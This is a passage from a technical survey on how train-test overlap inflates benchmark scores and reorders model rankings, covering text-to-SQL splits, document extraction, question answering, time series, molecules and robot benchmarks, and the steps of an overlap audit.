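A template split guarantees new query shapes, but it does not control how they differ from those in training. One test query might differ from a training query by a single extra condition, while another might need an SQL keyword that never occurs in training. *Compositional generalisation* is a narrower ability, which Oren, Herzig and colleagues (2020) describe in *Improving Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* as handling new structures built from components that the model saw in training. To test it, a split must use similar components in the training and test data but combine them differently.

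Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, turned this into two numbers. *Atoms* are the basic parts of an example and *compounds* are combinations of them. Let pₖ be the share of atom or compound k in the training data and qₖ its share in the test data. The similarity of the two distributions is the Chernoff coefficient:

C_α(P, Q) = Σₖ pₖ^α · qₖ^(1−α)

It equals 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. The two divergences are

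atom divergence = 1 − C_0.5(training atoms, test atoms)

compound divergence = 1 − C_0.1(training compounds, test compounds)

A *maximum compound divergence* split makes the second number as large as possible while keeping the first close to zero.

Suppose each query on the billing database either lists or counts customers, and filters by either invoice amount or invoice date. These four operations are the atoms, and each query is a compound of two. The invoice question lists customers and filters by amount. The table shows one test set and two possible training sets.

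| Compound | Test | Training set 1 | Training set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List, by amount | 50% | 0% | 5% |
| Count, by date | 50% | 0% | 5% |
| List, by date | 0% | 50% | 45% |
| Count, by amount | 0% | 50% | 45% |

Each atom makes up a quarter of all atoms in every column, so the atom divergence is 0 in both cases. With training set 1, no compound has a positive share on both sides, and the compound divergence is 1. With training set 2 it is

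1 − 2 × (0.05^0.1 × 0.5^0.9) ≈ 0.21

With an exponent of 0.5, as used for atoms, the result would be 0.68. The small exponent is based on the idea that a compound is no longer new once it has occurred even a few times in training, so its exact frequency there should count for little.

Keysers and colleagues generated their data from explicit rules, so they knew the atoms and compounds of every example. Questions that people write don't come with this information. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (Shaw, Chang and colleagues, 2020) adapts the method to existing datasets by taking atoms and compounds from the target query alone.

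A simpler approach is to split by length. In *Shifted PAUQ*, Somov and Tutubalina (2023) used PAUQ, a corrected version of Spider (described in the next subsection). They masked values and names, sorted the resulting templates by length and put the longest in the test set, about a fifth of the data. They then removed test queries with any token that was absent from training. The training templates averaged 15 tokens and the test templates 42. RESDSQL, a specialised model, returned the right result for 74 percent of questions on the original split and 30 percent on the length split. T5-base fell from 45 to 8 percent. On all the splits, both models reproduced compounds that were absent from training much less often than compounds in general. On the original split, RESDSQL reproduced 48 percent of the absent compounds and 82 percent of all compounds.

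Their 2025 paper compares the splits on newer models. The numbers are execution accuracy, the percentage of queries that return the same result as the reference query. The template and length splits use the same databases in training and test.

| Model | Database split | Template split | Length split |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 63 | 69 | 24 |
| T5-3B | 71 | 74 | 28 |
| Llama 3 8B, fully fine-tuned | 73 | 70 | 36 |
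| GPT-4 with retrieved examples | 77 | 86 | 66 |

All four models succeed on new templates most of the time, unlike the models of 2018, which failed almost completely. New databases were harder than new templates for T5 and GPT-4 but not for Llama 3. The table has no random split for comparison, so we can't tell how much the new templates lowered the scores. GPT-4 received the five most similar training questions with their queries. Under the template split, these could come from the same database as the test question, which may explain part of its 86 percent.

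### A new database by the same hands

A firm that sells a question-answering tool to many customers needs it to work on databases that were not in its training data. *Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) made this the standard test. Eleven students spent about 1,000 hours writing 10,181 questions and 5,693 distinct queries for 200 databases, most of them with several linked tables. For their experiments, the researchers added some older data and put 146 databases in training, 20 in validation and 40 in test. They also split the same questions at random. Exact matching required every clause of a query to agree with the reference, apart from the values.

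| Model | Random split | Database split |
|---|---|---|
| Basic translation network | 9.4 | 3.7 |
| With attention | 15.9 | 4.8 |
| With copying | 14.1 | 5.3 |
| SQLNet | 18.3 | 12.4 |
| TypeSQL | 33.0 | 8.2 |

The choice of split changed the models' ranking as well as their scores. TypeSQL led by almost 15 points on the random split, where the test databases also appeared in training, but scored below SQLNet when the test databases were new. Yu and colleagues attribute its drop to its use of column names to interpret the words of a question. A developer who relied on the random split would have picked the worse model for new customers' databases.

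Accuracy on Spider's database split rose quickly, to about 70 percent by 2020. But the training and test databases still had much in common, partly by design. Annotators had to cover the same list of SQL features for every database and, when several queries would answer a question, all choose the same one. They left out vague questions and those that needed outside knowledge. The researchers also rewrote abbreviated column names such as "stu_id" as plain words, so that models would not have to decode them. These choices are reasonable for a first benchmark, but together they give the test databases the same style as the training databases, as with the schemas of SGD. Subject matter may overlap too. Most of the 138 domains have one database, but a few, such as flight information, have several, and a split by database can put some of these in training and others in test.

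### Saying the column name aloud

Spider's questions also tend to contain the names of the columns that the query needs. A Spider-like version of the invoice question would be "Which customers have an invoice *amount* greater than 500?", and a model can find the right column by matching the word "amount", which the original question does not contain.

Suhr, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Unexplored Generalization Challenges for Cross-Database Semantic Parsing*, measured this by comparing Spider with the eight datasets that Finegan-Dollak's team had collected. They trained a model on Spider and WikiSQL and tested it on all eight, which different researchers had built at different times for different purposes. Deng, Awadallah and colleagues (2020), in *Structure-Grounded Pretraining for Text-to-SQL*, repeated the count of column names under a stricter rule, excluding questions whose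 query compares no column with a value. In the table, "named" is the percentage of questions that mention every column compared with a value, and accuracy is the execution accuracy of the Suhr team's model.

| Test data | Named (Suhr) | Named (Deng) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 72.4 | 39.2 | 69.0 |
| GeoQuery | 32.4 | 3.9 | 41.6 |
| IMDB | 4.6 | 1.0 | 24.6 |
| Yelp | 7.0 | 8.0 | 19.8 |
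| Academic | 8.2 | 11.4 | 8.2 |
| Restaurants | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.7 |
| Advising | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| ATIS | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Scholar | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

The two counts differ on how common the habit is in Spider, but in both it is far more common there than in any other dataset. The fall in accuracy from 69 percent to nearly zero has several other causes, though. ATIS has 32 tables, while Spider's databases average about five, and ATIS queries join many more tables. Each dataset also has conventions that a model new to it could not guess. In Scholar, the reference answer to "papers on semantic parsing" returns the papers' identification numbers, so a model that returns their titles is marked wrong. In GeoQuery, the "smallest" city is the one with the fewest people, but the "smallest" state is the one with the least area. In Restaurants, a "good" restaurant has a rating above 2.5. Suhr and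 colleagues removed many questions that seemed impossible without training data from the same source, but the examples from Scholar and GeoQuery show how hard it is to remove them all. The near-zero scores therefore understate what the model could do for a user who would accept titles.

Deng and colleagues ran a better controlled test. They took 508 of the 1,034 questions in Spider's validation set and removed or paraphrased the column names, without changing the databases or the queries. For example, "the stadium with the highest capacity" became the stadium "that can accommodate the most people". With access to only the schema, RAT-SQL, one of the best systems of the time, had an execution accuracy of 69.8 percent on the full validation set and 52.4 percent on the rewritten questions. With access to the values stored in the database as well, it scored 72.3 and 62.1 percent. The loss was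 probably smaller because the stored values are another clue to the right column. Some of the loss in both cases comes from the choice of questions, because the 508 are more complex than the validation set as a whole.

The rewritten questions also reversed the ranking of GRAPPA and STRUG, two methods of pretraining a model on tables before it learns text-to-SQL. GRAPPA uses artificial questions with the column names inserted directly, whereas STRUG, which Deng's team developed, uses Wikipedia tables and sentences that people wrote about them. In exact matching, GRAPPA led on Spider by 73.4 to 72.7, a difference too small to mean much, but STRUG led on the rewritten questions by 62.2 to 59.3. The reversal still fits the idea that GRAPPA's training had prepared it for questions that name the columns, as Spider's often do.

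### When the schema changes under the model

A database can also become unfamiliar after a model is in use, if its owners reorganise it. The billing firm might move invoice amounts into a separate table, so the same question about invoices would need a query with another join. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested such changes in *EvoSchema* using BIRD, a text-to-SQL benchmark whose databases have about three times as many columns as Spider's. They kept each question fixed, altered the schema in one of ten ways and adjusted the reference query where necessary. They fine-tuned four open models, including Meta's 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, once on the original data and once on that data plus examples with altered schemas. They also tested GPT-4 without fine-tuning. The table gives execution accuracy for the main changes.

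| Schema | Code Llama, original training | Code Llama, altered schemas added | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 58 | 57 | 47 |
| Columns renamed | 54 | 52 | 45 |
| Tables renamed | 56 | 55 | 47 |
| Irrelevant tables added | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| Tables split | 38 | 46 | 47 |
| Tables merged | 43 | 45 | 45 |

New names lowered Code Llama's score by only a few points, a much smaller drop than the dialogue models had on the rewritten schemas of SGD-X. Irrelevant tables lowered it by 18 points, although they do not change the correct query. The researchers examined the model's errors and found that the models had learned to join every table they were shown, because the training inputs listed only the tables each query needed. The unaltered test inputs also listed only the needed tables, an overlap that came from how the researchers prepared the inputs and not from any database. The score of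 58 percent therefore included the benefit of a shortcut that would not work in a real database with dozens of tables.

The rows are only roughly comparable because the number of usable test questions varies, from 569 for merged tables to 1,068 for the originals. GPT-4 also looks steadier here than in a smaller check, in which people judged 200 answers for each type of change. In that check, adding irrelevant tables lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 62 to 56 percent and Code Llama's from 65 to 46 percent.

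To test whether familiarity with the databases would help, the team made another split with the same databases in training and test. They scored from 0 to 100 how well the tables in each generated query matched those in the reference. With the original training, Code Llama's score still fell from 87 to 61 when irrelevant tables appeared in the input. Training it with irrelevant tables recovered most of the loss in the main experiment, raising the score from 58 to 88, but lowered the score on split tables from 72 to 67. Only training on a mixture of all the alterations improved both scores.

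## How much has hidden overlap changed scores and rankings in other fields?

In text-to-SQL, overlap raised scores and sometimes put the wrong model first, as with TypeSQL on Spider. A wrong ranking does more harm to anyone using a benchmark to choose a model, because raising every model's score equally wouldn't change the choice. Researchers in other fields have measured how far scores fall when the overlap is removed, and some have also checked whether the ranking of methods changes.

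### Receipts from the same shop

The closest real counterpart to the invoice example is SROIE, a 2019 competition dataset of 1,000 scanned receipts, 650 for training and 350 for testing. A program must extract the business's name, its address, the date and the total price. In *Information Redundancy and Biases in Public Document Information Extraction Benchmarks* (2023), Laatiri, Ratnamogan and colleagues grouped the receipts by business. Receipts from the same business share a layout, a name and an address, so a model that recognises the business can give two of the four answers from memory. Each business had between 1 and 76 receipts, and 75 percent of the test receipts had a layout that also occurred in training.

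They also examined FUNSD, a set of scanned forms in which a program must find the printed questions and the answers that people filled in. Nothing in FUNSD records which forms came from the same template, so Laatiri and colleagues compared the questions printed on them. If Q_A is the set of questions on form A and Q_B the set on form B, then

overlap(A, B) = |Q_A ∩ Q_B| / max(|Q_A|, |Q_B|)

If two hospital forms have 20 and 18 questions and share 15, their overlap is the number of shared questions divided by the number in the longer form, or 15/20 = 0.75. A form that asks only for a name and a date has an overlap of 2/20 = 0.1 with the 20-question form, even if both questions appear there. Dividing by the number in the shorter form would give 1 and put two unrelated forms in one group. The team grouped some forms by hand, tried several thresholds, and chose 0.7 because it best reproduced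 those groups. At that threshold, 8 of the 50 test forms, or 16 percent, shared a template with a training form. No group had more than four forms.

Laatiri and colleagues then made both splits group-disjoint and fine-tuned fourteen models on the old and new versions. Some models receive only a document's text, some also receive each word's position, and some receive the image as well. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of a model's extractions that are correct with the share of correct items it extracts. Each score is an average over four training runs.

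| Model | Input | SROIE, official | SROIE, rebuilt | FUNSD, official | FUNSD, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Text | 92.5 | 81.0 | 61.0 | 55.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | Text | 95.0 | 87.9 | 82.4 | 80.3 |
| LayoutLM-large | Text, positions | 94.7 | 84.8 | 84.3 | 86.0 |
| LiLT-base | Text, positions | 95.4 | 89.4 | 87.4 | 84.8 |
| LayoutLMv2-large | Text, positions, image | 96.6 | 88.0 | 88.8 | 90.1 |
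| LayoutLMv3-large | Text, positions, image | 95.9 | 88.5 | 89.8 | 89.9 |

The average F1 on SROIE fell from 94.34 to 85.60. Laatiri and colleagues report average losses of 10.5 points for text-only models and 7.5 for models that also use the layout, but those figures match the smaller "base" versions. All fourteen models in their tables lost points, and the averages across them are 9.6 and 8.0, so the advantage of using the layout is small compared with the overall loss. The advantage isn't consistent either, since the text-only RoBERTa-large lost 7 points and LayoutLM-large lost 10. On FUNSD, where few forms shared a template, the reported losses were 3.5 points for text-only models and 0.5 for models that use the layout.

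On SROIE, LayoutLMv2-large fell from first to fourth, and LiLT rose from fourth to first. Spearman's rank correlation between the two lists of fourteen models is about 0.85, where 1 means the orders agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. LiLT won by 0.9 points, with no measure of how much the four runs differed, so I would not read much into its win. The eight best models on the official split were within 2 points of each other, so a small change in scores could reorder them. The rebuilt test set also contains different documents, some of which may be easier or harder. Removing overlap cannot explain why two models gained more than a point on FUNSD's stricter split.

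### Questions with a twin in the training set

Repeated questions are harder to detect than repeated forms, because people can ask the same thing in many ways. Researchers had randomly split three standard datasets for open-domain question answering, in which a system answers factual questions on any subject: Natural Questions (search-engine queries), TriviaQA (from trivia websites) and WebQuestions (also from a search engine). None had an exact duplicate question in both the training and test sets.

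Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, looked for two looser kinds of overlap, in answers and in questions. They searched the training data for each test answer, ignoring differences in capitals, punctuation and articles, and found 64 percent of the test answers for Natural Questions, 72 percent for TriviaQA and 58 percent for WebQuestions. They also drew 1,000 test questions from each dataset. For each question, three annotators read up to 50 training questions with a similar answer and marked any that asked the same thing. The share of test questions with a match was 33, 34 and 28 percent, respectively. In a sample of 100 matches, 81 differed by only one or two words, as in "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and "who does max voice in a goofy movie".

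They used the annotations to score each system separately on three kinds of question: those with a twin in training, those with only the answer in training, and those with neither. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on Natural Questions. Open-book systems look up Wikipedia passages before answering, while closed-book systems rely on what training stored in their parameters.

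| System | Type | All questions | Question repeated | Only answer repeated | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | Open-book | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| RAG | Open-book | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| DPR | Open-book | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
| T5-11B | Closed-book | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART | Closed-book | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Lookup, neural | Nearest neighbour | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
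| Lookup, word-based | Nearest neighbour | 22.2 | 56.8 | 4.1 | 0.0 |

The two lookups at the bottom return the answer to the most similar training question, so they cannot produce a new answer. They play the same role as the query-picking baseline in text-to-SQL. The neural lookup beat BART on Natural Questions and, by 28.9 to 26.7, on TriviaQA, but trailed it by one point on WebQuestions. BART can in principle generate any answer, but on questions without overlap it scored 0.8, 0.8 and 1.6 percent on the three datasets. If a third of the test questions have near-duplicates in the training data and BART gets 67.6 percent of them right, those questions account for about 22 of its 26.5 points. By the same calculation, they account for 23 of FiD's 51.4 points, less than half.

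Memorization does not explain all of the drop from the "repeated" column to the "neither" column. Lewis and colleagues point out that common answers, such as countries and public figures, are more likely to recur in training, so the "neither" column is left with rarer and probably harder answers. Measuring the effect of overlap fairly would require testing the same questions with and without their near-duplicates in the training data.

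On Natural Questions, the five trained systems ranked in the same order on questions without overlap as they did overall, although T5-11B did best on repeated questions. The ranking also held on TriviaQA. On WebQuestions, however, RAG led T5-11B and DPR overall but came last of the three on new questions, by about one point. These systems are now obsolete. Developers seldom train current language models on these datasets, so copies of the questions in pretraining web text are likely to matter more than the official training sets.

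### The same recording, the same person

Researchers usually compare classifiers for time series, such as heartbeats or power consumption, on the UCR archive, which has 128 datasets with fixed splits. In *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026) traced every dataset to its source. AI agents drafted and checked the records, and the team decided the disputed cases. They found that in 41 datasets the test set is not independent of the training set. In 17 of these, at least one test series is identical to a training series. The other 24 have no exact copies, but their training and test sets share people, devices or recording sessions.

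As with diagnosis and prognosis, having the same person in the training and test data is a flaw in some tasks but not in others. One dataset holds muscle signals from five people, and the classifier must recognise the type of grasp. All five people appear in both parts, so the score cannot show how well the classifier would do on a sixth person. In a sister dataset, the classifier must recognise which of the five people produced the signal, so the same people have to appear in both parts. The test recordings should come from a different session, but each person was recorded in only one.

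The records for another 65 datasets are not detailed enough to tell whether people or sessions overlap, so 41 is a lower bound. Swelam and colleagues could confirm that the sources were separate in only seven datasets.

They measured the effect of exact copies with MiniRocket, a fast and widely used classifier. The table separates test series that have a copy in the training data from those that don't. The last column averages the two groups, weighted by size, which gives the accuracy a benchmark would report. PEMS-SF comes from UEA, a companion archive for series with several channels.

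| Dataset | Test series with a copy | Accuracy on copies | Accuracy on the rest | Whole test part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS-SF | 45.7% | 100.0 | 68.1 | 82.7 |
| PowerCons | 37.2% | 100.0 | 99.1 | 99.4 |
| Crop | 16.4% | 99.2 | 72.2 | 76.6 |
| Worms | 13.0% | 100.0 | 70.1 | 74.0 |
| ElectricDevices | 2.7% | 36.5 | 75.2 | 74.2 |
| InlineSkate | 1.1% | 100.0 | 47.1 | 47.7 |

The difference between the last two columns equals the share of copies times the gap in accuracy between copies and the rest, so the amount of overlap alone predicts little about how much scores change. The share of copies in PowerCons is more than twice that in Crop, but copies add only 0.3 points on PowerCons, against 4.4 on Crop, because the classifier gets nearly everything in PowerCons right anyway. In ElectricDevices, some copies have different labels in the training and test data, so memorizing them lowers accuracy.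 *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) is a controlled study of the same ceiling effect in tabular data. Planting duplicates added 4.8 and 3.6 AUC points on the two datasets where they mattered most, while a dataset with a clean AUC near 1 had almost no room for any kind of leak to raise it.

Swelam and colleagues tested only one classifier this way, so their audit doesn't show whether the copies have changed the archive's rankings. It also doesn't measure how much scores change when the same people appear in the training and test data, which is the more common of the two problems.

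*Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) estimates how much overlap raises scores on microscope slides of tumours. Many slide benchmarks draw on The Cancer Genome Atlas, whose identifiers record the patient and the site that supplied the tissue. The paper uses these identifiers to divide test slides into clean and contaminated ones. A model scored 3 to 8 points higher on the contaminated slides in all four subsets examined. The clean group was small, so the size of the gap is uncertain, and the check would have missed slides that had lost their identifiers.

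### Lines of code born together

In the cases so far, training and test data shared structure in the inputs, but they can also share it in the outcome. Gurov (2026), in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, followed 32.5 million lines of code in 120 software projects and tried to predict how long each would last. He used only features known when a programmer added the line, so they couldn't contain information from the future. An early version of his model still reached an AUC of 0.92 on a split by file, a score he didn't believe.

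His measure for the later models is concordance, the share of pairs of lines that a model puts in the right order of risk. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. He kept the model and the lines fixed and changed only the split. For lines that developers removed with their file or in a large deletion, concordance was

- 0.83 when the split kept each file in one part,
- about 0.75 when it kept together all lines added by one commit (a single saved change to the code), or all lines in one directory,
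- 0.72 when the model trained on the past and predicted the next six months.

The split by file therefore added about 0.11 to concordance, mainly because it put lines from the same commit in both training and test data. One commit often adds lines to several files, and those lines share a context and much of their later fate. Shared deletions explain less of the increase, although developers do delete code in bulk. Of the lines in one test half-year that were deleted within a year, 44 percent went in the 100 largest deletions. Gurov had attributed the increase to shared deletions in an earlier draft, then tested this by keeping all lines of one deletion on the same side of the split. Concordance fell only to 0.77.

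The leak changed a conclusion about which outcomes are predictable. Within a single project, the file split gave a concordance of 0.71 for removal. In the forward test on the same half-year, removal scored 0.61, and over all five forward tests it averaged about 0.55, little better than chance. *Local revision*, meaning small edits to a line where it stands, averaged 0.71 over the five forward tests, and replacing the file split lowered its concordance by only 0.05 to 0.06. Comparing the file-split score for removal with the forward-test average for local revision would therefore make the two look equally predictable.

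### Molecules and their near relatives

Drug-discovery benchmarks test how well a model predicts a property of a molecule, such as how fast the liver clears it or whether it binds to a given protein. In *Auditing widely used biomolecular benchmarks reveals systematic data inconsistencies*, Schuh, Daniluk and Sieber (2026) checked 51 such datasets from several popular collections. Because the same molecule can be written in several ways, they converted every molecule to a standard notation, then looked for test molecules that also occur in the training or validation data. Most datasets had some overlap, and the highest rate was just under 5 percent, in a liver-clearance dataset.

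Close relatives of training molecules are much more common in test sets than exact copies. In 28 datasets that the team examined in more detail, 1.3 percent of the test molecules were exact copies of training molecules and 7.1 percent were near-copies. Another 31.5 percent shared a scaffold, the framework of rings at a molecule's core, with some training molecule. The remaining test molecules were clean, apart from 0.9 percent with duplicate or contradictory labels. *MassSpecGym in the Wild* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for identifying molecules from their mass spectra, also reports that a split on exact structures can still leave many training molecules that are similar to the test molecules. Schuh and colleagues don't count relatives as contamination, since chemists often need predictions for variants of a known compound. However, they regard good results on relatives as weaker evidence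 that a model can handle new chemistry.

To measure how much copies can raise a score, Schuh and colleagues copied growing shares of the test set, with its labels, into the training set and retrained three kinds of model. When they copied the whole test set, ROC AUC rose by 0.177 on average. Because this is the most extreme case, the figure is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of what the copies already in the data contribute.

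They also tested the ranking without retraining anything, by scoring each model's existing predictions on different selections of test molecules. On selections of clean molecules only, the original leader remained first in 23 of the 28 datasets, so exact copies had not produced most of the winners. The order was much less stable on selections with many copies and near-copies. They measured this with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. With copies and near-copies at their actual frequency, τ averaged 0.54, so about 77 percent of pairs kept their order. When such molecules made up three quarters of the selection, it averaged 0.47. Contradictory labels disrupted the order more, with a τ of 0.33.

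Random selections of the same size were unstable too, so part of the reshuffling is the noise of small test sets. That study also used standard models that the team trained itself, chiefly decision-tree ensembles, rather than entries on public leaderboards. Koleiev, Stratiichuk and colleagues (2026) examined leaderboard entries in *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting*. They took the top three models on each of 22 drug-property leaderboards, ten different models in all, and tried to run them from the published code. Three passed every check, three had some form of data leakage, and the rest failed for reasons that included missing code and software that would not run. The team, led from the company Receptor.AI, also deliberately tuned its own models on the public test sets and found that this could raise their rank substantially, so a leaderboard can be wrong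 even when the split is sound.

### Robots that meet the same scene again

A vision-language-action model controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction. LIBERO, one of the most common simulated tests for such models, has 130 tasks with 50 demonstrations each, according to *How Much of Your VLA Is kNN* (2026). Developers fine-tune a model on the demonstrations, then test it on the same tasks from a fixed set of starting positions.

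Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *LIBERO-PRO* that a test task has the same instruction, background, objects and goal as its training task. Only the starting positions of the objects differ, by amounts that are hard to see. They altered one thing at a time. When they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a tin of alphabet soup, the model still reached for the same place and picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, it closed the gripper on air. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, it carried out nearly the same movement as before.

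The LIBERO-PRO benchmark tests such changes with new object positions, altered objects, reworded instructions, new goals and different surroundings. Like SGD-X with its reworded schemas, it changes the test and leaves the training data alone. Zhou and colleagues ran OpenVLA, an open model, and π0 and its successor π0.5, both from the company Physical Intelligence. All three score above 90 percent on the standard test. When objects were moved in one group of tasks, OpenVLA and π0 failed every attempt and π0.5 succeeded in 38 percent, a large difference that the standard scores had not shown.

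The table shows results from others who have since used LIBERO-PRO and a similar test, LIBERO-Plus. The scores are success rates in percent, and the developers did no extra training for the altered tests.

| Model | Standard LIBERO | Altered test | Which altered test |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 88.5 | 36.0 | LIBERO-PRO, average of five kinds of change |
| π0 with semantic anchoring | 90.8 | 40.5 | LIBERO-PRO, average of five kinds of change |
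| ABot-M0 | 96.75 | 80.03 | LIBERO-Plus, 10,030 variants |

The π0 figures come from *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* (2026), which proposes the method in the second row. That method's lead over plain π0 grew from 2.3 to 4.5 points, and the ranking did not change. The ABot-M0 figures come from *RoboSeed* (2026). They can't be used to judge whether ABot-M0 is more robust than π0, because LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO make different changes. *APT* (2026) uses standard LIBERO to check that a model can do familiar tasks, not to claim superiority. Its model beat π0 and UniVLA on both standard LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus.

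Zhou and colleagues conclude that the high scores reflect rote memorisation. The soup and missing-bottle examples support this for the models they tested. A score of zero after an object has moved is harder to interpret, because the object's position barely varies across the demonstrations for each task, so a model had little chance to learn to handle the change. The score may reflect the narrow training data as much as any tendency of the model to memorise. In either case, the standard test cannot distinguish a model that locates the bottle from one that moves to the bottle's usual position.

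### Tables and rows already seen

*TRL-BENCH* (Pang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for models that turn tables, columns or rows into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that other programs can use. It keeps each model fixed and trains only a small classifier on the embeddings. One task is to decide whether two tables can be joined, as the customer and invoice tables in the billing database can. The source data had a random split of *pairs*, so the customer and invoice pair could be in training and the customer and payment pair in the test. The classifier would then have already seen the customer table.

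When Pang and colleagues switched to a table-disjoint split, in which no test table occurs in training, F1 on this task fell by 0.212 on average. That is 21 points on the 100-point scale used for SROIE, more than twice the loss there. The average does not show whether the models' ranking changed, but Pang and colleagues did compare rankings in record linkage, where the classifier decides whether two rows describe the same thing. The usual splits there put different pairs of rows in training and test, but the same row can appear in both. The team made row-disjoint versions of ten datasets and compared 14 models. The rank correlation between the usual and row-disjoint splits was 0.94.

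The order in record linkage probably held because every model in TRL-Bench feeds the same kind of small classifier. If the classifier does the memorising, all the models gain from the overlap to a similar degree. Rankings did shift substantially in the benchmark's experiment on union search, where a program looks for tables whose rows could be added to a given table. A simple baseline that counts shared cell values scored 1.000, because the correct tables mostly repeated values from the given one. When Pang and colleagues removed correct tables that shared 70 percent or more of their values with the given table, the baseline fell to 0.008. This overlap is between a search query and its answer, not between training and test data, but it shows that removing a shortcut can reorder a leaderboard when some methods use the shortcut much better than others.

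Whether a ranking changes also depends on how close the scores were at the start, as on SROIE. The size of the drop is a poor guide. FUNSD got a new leader after a drop of less than 2 points, while the order on Natural Questions stayed the same after much larger ones.

| Test | Shared with training | Change in score | Order of methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| SROIE receipts | Business, with its layout, name and address | Mean F1 94.3 → 85.6 | New leader, by 0.9 points; rank correlation about 0.85 |
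| FUNSD forms | Form template | Mean F1 78.6 → 77.0 | New leader, by 0.3 points |
| Natural Questions, new questions and answers only | Question or answer | FiD 51.4 → 34.5; BART 26.5 → 0.8 | Same for the five trained systems |
| UCR archive, Crop dataset | Identical series | 76.6 → 72.2 | One classifier tested |
| Removal of code lines | Commit that added the lines | Concordance 0.83 → 0.72 | One kind of model tested |
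| 28 drug-property datasets, clean molecules only | Copies and near relatives of molecules | Rankings only | Same leader in 23 of 28 |
| LIBERO, altered as LIBERO-PRO | Scene, objects and instruction | π0 88.5 → 36.0 | Improved π0 still ahead; gap between π0 and π0.5 much wider |
| TRL-Bench, joinable tables | One table of the pair | F1 down by 0.212 | Not shown by the average |
| TRL-Bench, record linkage | Single rows | Rankings only | Rank correlation 0.94 |

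## How can overlap be found in an existing benchmark?

Most of the audits described so far began with a suspicion about one kind of repetition, such as receipts from the same shop. An *overlap audit* is a systematic search for shared structure between the parts of a split. It starts with cheap, certain checks and ends with those that need human judgement:

1. List every field by which two examples could be related, and every dataset that the model trained on.
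2. Search for exact duplicates between the training and test parts.
3. Normalise the examples, for instance by ignoring capitals and spacing, and search again.
4. Compare structural fingerprints, which keep an example's form but drop its names and values.
5. Find each test example's nearest neighbours in the training part, by wording and by embedding.
6. Have people judge a sample of pairs, and set the similarity threshold from their judgements.
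7. Report the overlap at each level, such as example, template, schema and source.

### What to list first

The first fields to check for overlap are the recorded ones, such as patient, supplier, database and date. The history of the data may suggest others. For example, RVL-CDIP is a standard benchmark of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories such as invoice, letter and resume. Larson and Leach (2026) audited it in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* and explain that the pages come from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, in which the parties stamped a number on nearly every page they handed over. Pages with neighbouring numbers tend to belong to the same category, so the stamped number is also worth checking, although no column of the benchmark records it.

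A recorded field may also mean less than its name suggests. *How Far Do Foundation Models Transfer to Infant Signals?* (2026) audits three collections of infant sounds. No group crossed the split in any of them, but a group was not the same as an infant or a recording. In one collection, five pairs of training and test clips were slices of a single long recording of laughter. Software cannot correct this. For example, bioLeak, an R package, stops with an error if any group occurs on both sides of a fold. If a user names the row number as the group, the check passes even if every patient has four rows, because no row number repeats.

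An overlap check can miss shared problems if it leaves out some of the training datasets. Guo and Huang (2026), in *Construction Contracts for Generated Embedded Domain-Specific Language Programs*, trained a language model to write quantum circuits. Of 100 test problems of one type, 46 were absent from the two main training sets, but only 20 were absent from every set used at any stage. On those 20, the improvement they were studying was no longer distinguishable from zero, although 20 problems are too few to show that it had vanished.

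Overlap can also occur between related datasets, where it is easy to overlook. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) examines models that learn from human ratings to score image captions. The ratings come in three collections, Polaris, Nebula and Spica. Within each collection, at most 2.2 percent of the test samples also appear in the training set. But the Spica training set contains 68.4 percent of the Polaris test samples, nearly always with identical ratings. A model trained on Spica and tested on Polaris has therefore already seen most of the test samples and their ratings.

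### Copies that an exact search misses

An exact search usually computes a hash, a short code that is the same for identical content, and looks for codes that occur in both the training and test data. The search should use the content itself rather than file names. Zhang and colleagues compared decoded pixels and caption text because file names were not stable across the three collections. Changing a single byte changes the hash, so hashing misses copies that differ even slightly. In the infant recordings, hashing found no copies, but comparing waveforms found 13 pairs in one collection that were the same sound exported twice.

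Normalisation catches some of these cases. *Leakage*, a guide to the Python library eval-toolkit, describes a first pass that unifies text encodings, collapses spaces and ignores capitals, and a stronger one that removes emoji and invisible characters. The library can also compare tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads, because two different strings can produce the same tokens.

How much of the text to remove before comparing examples depends on the kind of overlap the auditor is looking for. *Arya Forge* (2026) describes a system for checking financial training data that keeps numbers and signs when it searches for near-duplicates, because changing a number changes the fact. An auditor looking for shared templates should instead blank out the values. The system also rejects an empty training file, because any test set would appear to have no overlap with it.

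### Two schemas with no name in common

Neither search would connect the first two of these schemas:

```
A: patients(patient_id, dob, sex)
   visits(visit_id, patient_id, admitted)

B: clients(client_id, birth_date, gender)
   appointments(appt_id, client_id, start)

C: admissions(visit_id, patient_id, dob, sex, admitted)
```

The Jaccard index measures how much two sets X and Y have in common:

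J(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

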